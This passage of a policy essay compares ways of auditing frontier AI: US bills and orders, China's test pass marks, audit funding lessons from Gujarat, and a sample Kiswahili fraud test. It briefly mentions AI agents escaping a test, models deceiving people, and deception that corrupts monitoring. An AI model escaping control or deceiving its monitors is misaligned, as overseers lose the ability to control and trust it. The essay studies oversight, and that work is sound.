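The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It adds that the order has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, do the assessments, and that the government's standards institute publish the criteria.

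The order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". It is unusually direct in addressing defenders with few resources. But without published criteria for trusted partners, a small hospital can't tell whether it has a chance of becoming one or what it would have to improve.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

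Under the FRONTIER Act, an annual audit would check whether a company follows its own safety plan, and a separate, continuing assessment would judge whether the plan is good enough.

The audit would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Neither the company nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The company could pay for the audit, but not on terms that depended on the result.

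Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation". The Commerce Department would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence. They would assess a company's internal use of its models as well as its public releases.

A verification organisation would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company couldn't edit the findings before officials saw them. The company would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommended corrections, and the organisation would then have 7 days to say whether that response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish it with redactions. If officials thought a redaction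 went too far, they could have the Commerce Department review it.

This would fill much of the gap that the Belfer Center study found in companies' public responses, but only for catastrophic risks and the largest companies.

The bill defines a reportable incident more broadly than SB 53 does. "Loss of control" of a model would count even if nobody got hurt, and so would any theft of its weights. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI could still have disputed whether agents that escaped a test qualified.

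The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. An order could apply to one use or one group of people, so it could be narrower than the June export order.

The bill's standard for acceptable risk has a weakness. A company meets it if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, regardless of who gets the benefits and who bears the risk. A model that made its paying customers much richer could pass even if most of the danger fell on people who never used it.

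The bill's path into law is uncertain. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that members of the new Congress favor heavy regulation, but that a bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

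### China's pass mark

China has the most specific test. A service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it opens to the public. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 describes how to do the assessment. The standard is formally optional, but regulators use it.

The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and test the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Western rules have no equivalent of the 5% limit, which protects people from having harmless requests refused.

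The 31 risks include discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and health. They also include content that violates "core socialist values", so the test protects the government's control of information as well as the public.

The standard applies its pass mark to the average score across all sampled questions and doesn't require a separate score for each language. If a tenth of the questions were in Uyghur, a model could get all of them wrong and still pass by getting everything else right.

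### Residents, users and people elsewhere

The EU's duties apply to any developer that offers its model in the EU, including American and Chinese developers, so European users benefit wherever the developer is based.

People outside the EU benefit if the developer applies the same fix everywhere. That is likely when the fix changes the model itself, since training and maintaining a separate version for each market is expensive. A filter or warning added to the product is much easier to limit to one region. If an EU test leads a company to retrain its model, for example, people in Kenya could be protected too, but they would not be protected by a warning that appears only on the company's European website.

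CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the EU code might show which practices will shape global expectations. If companies adopt the code worldwide, people outside the EU will be partly protected by a law they had no say in, but they will have no regulator of their own to complain to if a company stops following the code.

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition doesn't require the victims to be American. A company would have to consider an attack on a hospital system in Brazil if the damage was large enough. But the confidential reports would go to US federal officials and to any state attorneys general who asked for them, and the bill gives foreign governments no right to see them.

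The harm also has to come from a single incident. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed one person a week in each of 50 countries, about 2,600 people would die in a year, and none of those deaths would count towards a catastrophe under the bill. SB 53 has a similar definition. States could still regulate harm to children under the FRONTIER Act and use consumer protection law against companies that deploy AI, but neither power would help people in other countries much.

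China's measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt those offered only abroad. They therefore give little protection to someone in Nigeria who downloads a Chinese open-weight model, beyond any refusals the developer trained into the model for the Chinese market.

Executive Order 14409 is mostly about defending American systems, but its benefits could spread abroad because it sets up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates fixes.

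SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act mention languages only to make developers list the ones a model supports. A developer could list Yoruba without testing any safeguards in it. The FRONTIER Act would forbid developers from knowingly creating a false impression about the subjects they must report on, including supported languages. But that rule would be hard to use against a developer with weak safeguards in Yoruba, because "supported" may mean only that the model can write the language.

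### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more ambitious set of federal rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The proposal has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that the speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block a model's training or release.

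Amodei argues that only a law can ensure that every company complies. Congress had passed nothing on the subject eleven weeks after his first essay about it, despite the voluntary White House accord. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape to their own advantage. He argues that a company with one family of models and billions in revenue can afford the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but that these requirements would not work for the many small custom models businesses build for themselves.

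The size of this problem depends on where a law sets its thresholds. The FRONTIER Act's audit duty starts at $1 billion in AI spending. If an audit cost $10 million a year, three years of audits would cost 3% of that amount. A start-up with a budget of $20 million would fall below the threshold and would not have to buy an audit.

Sacks has a better case against the lighter duties in that bill. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its income, would have to publish a report on the model and disclose incidents. The count includes the original training of a model that the developer later modifies, so a small firm that adapted a very large open-weight model might count as a frontier developer, though the text is ambiguous. Commerce could raise the threshold to exclude such firms but could not lower it. If better methods made it possible to build a dangerous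 model with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

In October, Sacks objected to a threshold of 10^25 operations in a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The EU uses the same threshold, and California's is ten times higher. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. The disagreement is therefore at least partly about who should follow the rules. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of their protections.

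Two of Amodei's positions fit poorly with the charge of regulatory capture. A company that wanted rules for its own benefit would probably ask Congress to override state laws and limit its liability. But according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents.

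Anthropic could still gain from the plan because it already follows parts of it voluntarily, and a law would impose costs on its rivals that Anthropic has already accepted. That is a reason to examine the details closely, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad for the public. Mowshowitz supports Amodei on state laws and liability but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

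None of the five elements is about differences between groups of users. But the speed limit would protect people in every country until a developer beyond the reach of American law built an equally capable model. Amodei also wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety.

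## Which arrangements would make protection more even?

How evenly outside testing protects people depends largely on who chooses the evaluator and who chooses the questions. In an experiment on pollution audits in India, auditors reported much more honestly when the companies they audited no longer chose or paid them. But even an honest evaluator won't find a model's weakness in Kiswahili if nobody pays for a test in that language. Regional institutes with their own access to models would be the most likely to run such a test. They would also need steady funding, which a levy on developers could supply, and a law that makes companies respond to their findings.

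### Five designs

Developers usually choose their outside evaluators and often pay them, while a few government institutes test models by agreement. Three other arrangements are still mostly proposals. A central body could collect a levy from developers and assign the evaluators. Governments could license private auditors, as the FRONTIER Act would. Regional institutes could get their own long-term access to models. Kenya's institute is the nearest example, although there is no public record of it running a model.

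| Design | Independence | Access | Expertise | Cost | Speed | Languages and regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | Weak | Deep, if the developer agrees | Strong on catastrophic risks | Falls on the developer | Fast, and can come before release | Whatever the developer asks for |
| Levy, with evaluators assigned | Stronger, if companies can't opt out | Needs an agreement or a law | As good as the pool of evaluators | Shared among developers | Fast once the pool exists | Good only if the fund sets money aside |
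| Government institute | Strong towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Sometimes before release, by agreement | Strong on security | Falls on taxpayers | Weeks for deep tests | Mostly its own country's concerns |
| Licensed private auditor | Moderate if the company still pays | A legal right, if the law grants one | Broad but scarce | Highest for deep audits | Slow to set up, then regular | Whatever the law lists |
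| Regional institute | Strong if nobody can withdraw its access | Often only after release | Strong on local languages and harms | Low for chatbots, higher for agents | Can start on release day | Best for its own region |

These ratings are rough, and the designs can overlap. For example, a levy could pay for the work of a regional institute.

### Honest auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996, its High Court set up an environmental audit system that required plants likely to pollute heavily to hire and pay a private firm each year to measure their emissions. The rules looked strict, since audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 plants, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could also disqualify inaccurate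 auditors.

The rules didn't work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, 2013). Of 473 plants, 240 stayed in the old system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent experts repeated a fifth of the auditors' visits, usually about six days later, and the auditors knew this might happen. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

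Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements.

Across all pollutants, 29% of reports in the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked in both systems at the same time reported more truthfully in the new one. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

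The improved audits cost roughly $580 more per plant per year, including $180 for the repeat visits. Duflo and colleagues valued the reduced pollution at about $7,275 per plant, but their estimates were too uncertain to rule out that society gained nothing overall.

A second experiment raised government inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The regulator cited the inspected plants more than twice as often but rarely imposed costly penalties. In a preliminary analysis, pollution did not fall significantly.

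Gujarat kept the main reform. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### From smokestacks to models

AI evaluation has a similar conflict of interest, because a developer that chooses its evaluators can stop inviting those that cause trouble. The behaviour of the Gujarat auditors who worked in both systems suggests that the terms of the work matter at least as much as the auditors' character. Licences and rotation alone may not fix the problem, since Gujarat already had both.

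The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so it is harder to tell which part of the reform mattered most. A fund that paid AI evaluators but let developers choose them might achieve much less.

Random assignment also requires enough qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on specialised safety evaluation of frontier AI. If only two organisations can test whether a model can help create novel biological weapons, choosing between them at random achieves little. Language tests are easier to assign, because many universities and research groups could grade replies in Kiswahili.

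Repeat checks should work well for language tests too, because a second group of speakers can read the same replies. They are harder for tests of a model's conduct. Two teams can measure the true level of pollution in a chimney with the same equipment, but experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is likely to deceive people.

AI evaluators may also be more honest to begin with. Duflo and colleagues thought their reform would matter less for Gujarat's largest plants, whose auditors were mostly big non-profit institutions with reputations to protect. METR and Apollo Research are more like those institutions than like a small firm selling cheap audits. With evaluators like these, false reports are probably less of a danger than unfavourable findings going unpublished or tests not being run.

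Random assignment would not fix that last problem. In Gujarat, the regulator decided which pollutants auditors had to measure, and the new system made those measurements more accurate but did not add any pollutants to the list. An AI fund that copied the reform could produce very reliable reports on safeguards in English and none on those in Kiswahili.

The reform also relied on a regulator that punished polluters. Almost 10% of plants had lost their water or electricity for some time in the year before the study, so a bad report could be expensive. AI companies rarely face similar penalties, as the Belfer Center's count of binding actions shows. The inspection experiment suggests that finding more problems may change little if penalties stay rare.

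### Boilers and bonds

Germany's TÜV inspection bodies are a more encouraging example of an industry organising its own testing. Koivula and Tlaie trace them to a steam boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. The model later spread to vehicles and medical devices.

The comparison between boilers and AI is only partly reassuring. Boiler owners stood to lose a building and perhaps workers in an explosion, so they had a strong reason to want honest inspections. An AI developer loses little when a stranger in Mombasa falls for a scam that its model wrote. Boiler inspectors also knew what a fault looked like, which AI evaluators are still working out.

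Credit ratings show what can go wrong when the company under assessment chooses the assessor. A company that issues bonds usually pays the agency that rates them, although investors rely on the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work on credit ratings in which more competition between agencies makes the information worse. Issuers can shop for the best rating, so a strict agency loses business.

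Almost everyone agrees that there should be more licensed AI auditors. A larger market mostly helps if someone other than the developer assigns the auditor, but if developers choose their own, it gives them more chances to find a lenient one.

### Money from a common pot

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate its models. When the company announced the arrangement in September 2026, it said the money should instead come from pooled or government sources, which don't exist yet.

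Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. Stanciuc reports that it is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and in December 2025 Anthropic (2025) had announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. This other business seems to break a condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluation organisations. The letter, published on the same day as the Accenture announcement, says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate, and no payment that depends on their findings.

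Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At mid-2025 spending levels, that came to between $10 million and $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose, pay and rotate the evaluators. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report interference.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a government version. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits, funded by a voluntary fee from companies. The voluntary fee is a weakness because AI companies, unlike Gujarat's plants, could opt out. A company that disliked its assigned auditor could presumably stop paying and leave, and the companies that most need testing may never join.

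Other possible payers include insurers, regulators and the businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. Brundage and colleagues like the idea of insurers paying, since insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, but don't recommend any particular payment arrangement because there is so little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Insurers would care mainly about harms that lead to claims, so they might neglect people who are unlikely to sue.

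### How much an audit can promise

Readers also need to know how far they can rely on an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four **AI Assurance Levels**, which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
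| 2. Moderate | Months; grey-box access, records, staff interviews | Sloppy practice, company tests picked for their good results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; white-box access, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
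| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor trusts most of what the company says. At level 2, it repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one the public gets. Level 4 would suit an arms-control treaty because it should convince even a reader who assumes the company is trying to cheat.

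In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They do not insist that someone other than the company pay until level 3. The Gujarat results are a reason to make that change earlier, since a central pool of money requires no new technology.

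Audit reports should state which languages and groups of users their conclusions cover, as well as the assurance level. An auditor could spend years inside a company and be almost certain that its safeguards work in English without ever testing another language.

### Getting neglected languages tested

An audit can achieve little if its scope is badly chosen. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed how employers behave.

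Adan and colleagues make the most detailed proposals for giving neglected regions more control over tests. They draw conditions from their study of African evaluations that anyone can check against a published report, and apply those conditions to Kenya's part in the July 2025 joint test of AI agents.

| Proposed condition | Kenya in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Each participant leads at least one type of harm or family of tasks, including the scoring | Partly met: Kenya wrote fraud tasks but did not set the scoring |
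| Each participant gets model access and computing power directly | Not met |
| Access lasts several years, on written terms that cover renewal | No public record |
| Tasks reflect local risks, and someone checks automated judges in each language | Partly met: the judges were among the least reliable in Kiswahili |
| Participants can publish separately and keep using the data and tools | Partly met: Kenyan staff were co-authors but had no documented right to rerun the tests |

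Long-term access matters because a safeguard can get worse with the next model. Adan and colleagues therefore want governments and international bodies to fund permanent institutes, with their own computing power, instead of single projects.

Local control over what counts as harm is more controversial. A Kenyan institute is more likely than a Californian company to know which scams are common in Kenya. But a government could use this power to define criticism of itself as harmful, and China's test already treats some political content as harmful. One compromise would let regional institutes add tests to a common core and publish their definitions of harm, but not let them force developers to block content.

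Lawmakers could also require a separate safety score for each language a model supports. Californian law already makes large developers list these languages, but developers could shorten their lists to avoid testing. A rule based on use would be harder to avoid, for example one that covered any language with more than a million monthly users.

Finally, developers would have a duty to address uneven protection and have the model retested. If a model failed clearly more often for one group than for another, the developer would have to explain the gap or reduce it by a deadline, and an outside evaluator would then test again. The retest needs new prompts, because a developer can read everything that evaluators send to its servers and could train the model on it. It should also include harmless requests, so that the developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything in that group's language.

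### Cost, secrecy, conflicting standards and capture

**Cost** is a fair objection to testing every language for every harm. Suppose each test produces 800 replies, and three native speakers each spend two minutes on every reply. That takes 80 hours. Covering 50 languages and 10 kinds of harm would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 people working full-time for a year. At $25 an hour, this would cost $1 million per model, about the same as one level 2 audit.

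A leading developer could afford that, but a start-up might not be able to. Brundage and colleagues accept that some small companies might not launch a product if they had to pay for an audit. A levy based on spending would help, because small companies would pay little. Testing the most widely used languages first would also reduce the cost, but speakers of languages like Igala, where the gaps may be widest, would have to wait.

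**Secrecy** is a weaker objection to language tests than to most other tests, because they need only prompts, not a model's weights or training details. Publishing the results could still show criminals which language to use. The institute could publish the failure rate at once and hold back the prompts that worked until the developer has had time to fix the problem.

**Conflicting standards** are a bigger problem. If 50 institutes each wrote their own tests and scoring rules, developers would face 50 sets of demands, and nobody could compare the results. A common platform like Singapore's solves this but leaves one institute in charge. Adan and colleagues point out that organisations that already have the infrastructure wrote most of the standards for independent evaluation, including AEF-1. A shared core of tests, with local tests added, would keep some results comparable and still let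 Kenya test for Kenyan scams.

The hardest objection is **capture**, where evaluators come to serve the companies they evaluate. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members are closely tied to the AI industry through their donors and through staff who move back and forth. A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), criticises the forum's AEF-1 standard because its conflict-of-interest check misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator might also soften a report in the hope of being invited back.

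A levy with assigned evaluators would remove the pressure that comes from payment and ease the fear of losing future work, but it would do nothing about job offers. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction. These would make it harder to recruit from a very small pool, so regulators might have to accept short waiting periods at first.

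Government bodies can be captured too. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left American agencies more exposed to partisan influence, and cites this in arguing for private auditors under federal oversight. But the clearinghouse it proposes for assigning auditors would also be federal, so politicians could put pressure on it. Having software assign auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would at least give officials less room to choose auditors they favour.

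### Testing for fraud in Kiswahili

To compare the five designs, suppose a developer is about to release a model, and the question is whether it helps people commit fraud in Kiswahili. The victims may never have used the model.

The test could start with 200 requests for help with scams, such as writing a fake message from a bank or a relative. A fraudster can write in English and ask for the message in Kiswahili, so testers should try each request in three forms: entirely in Kiswahili, in English but asking for a message in Kiswahili, and entirely in English. They should also try 100 harmless requests in each language, such as writing a bank's warning to its customers about scams. That makes 800 replies for Kiswahili speakers to grade.

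If the model helped with 20% of the scam requests in Kiswahili and 10% in English, a test with 200 requests in each language would give the gap a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. That would be enough to show that the 10-point gap is probably real.

| Design | Who commissions the test | Who runs it | Who publishes | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | The developer | A contractor with Kiswahili speakers | The contractor, if the developer approves | The developer, if it wants to |
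| Levy, with evaluators assigned | The fund | A qualified team drawn at random, with a second team regrading a fifth of the replies | The fund | The developer, under pressure from the published result |
| Government institute | The British or Kenyan institute | The same institute | The institute, within any agreement with the developer | The developer, plus the institute's own government |
| Licensed private auditor | The developer, because a law requires it | The auditor | The developer, with redactions that a regulator can review | The developer, with a regulator able to penalise it |
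| Regional institute | The institute | The institute, on its own account | The institute, without asking anyone | The developer, plus local banks and phone companies |

The developer could get a result fastest, because it could finish the test before release and fix the model before anyone used it to cheat a Kenyan family. But it might never think of the test, or might decide that Kiswahili speakers bring in too little money to justify the delay. If it hired a contractor, it could keep an embarrassing result private.

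If a levy funded the tests, testers would probably report the results honestly, for the reasons seen in Gujarat. But the fund's managers would have to choose a test for fraud in Kiswahili over hundreds of others. They might never choose it if they came from the same few American and British organisations that dominate evaluation today. Reserving, say, a fifth of the money for tests proposed by underrepresented regions would reduce that risk.

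The British institute has the skill to test for scams in East Africa and has access to some models before release, but it would have to justify the work to British taxpayers. Kenya's institute has an obvious reason to run the test and has already written fraud tasks, but it may lack the computing power.

A licensed auditor would have the strongest backing if a company refused to fix a problem, but it would examine only what the law required. The FRONTIER Act covers only large single incidents, so thousands of separate scams that each cost a family a month's wages would not count.

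A regional institute could start testing the model as soon as it went on sale. Even if the developer ignored the result, the institute could tell Kenyan banks and phone companies which kinds of message to expect, and they could warn their customers. The institute couldn't stop people from misusing the model before the test was finished, and it would have no power over a company in San Francisco.

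Combining these arrangements would work better than using any one alone. A compulsory levy could fund Kenya's institute under a five-year agreement that gave it access to each new model three weeks before release. The institute would write the test requests and decide what counted as helping a fraudster, and a randomly chosen team, perhaps at a university in Tanzania, would regrade a fifth of the replies. Both would publish their figures. The developer would have 30 days to respond and 90 days to fix the gap before a retest with new requests. Kenya probably couldn't enforce those deadlines alone, because a developer could leave its market. The European Union or California could enforce them if they required developers to answer findings from accredited institutes abroad.
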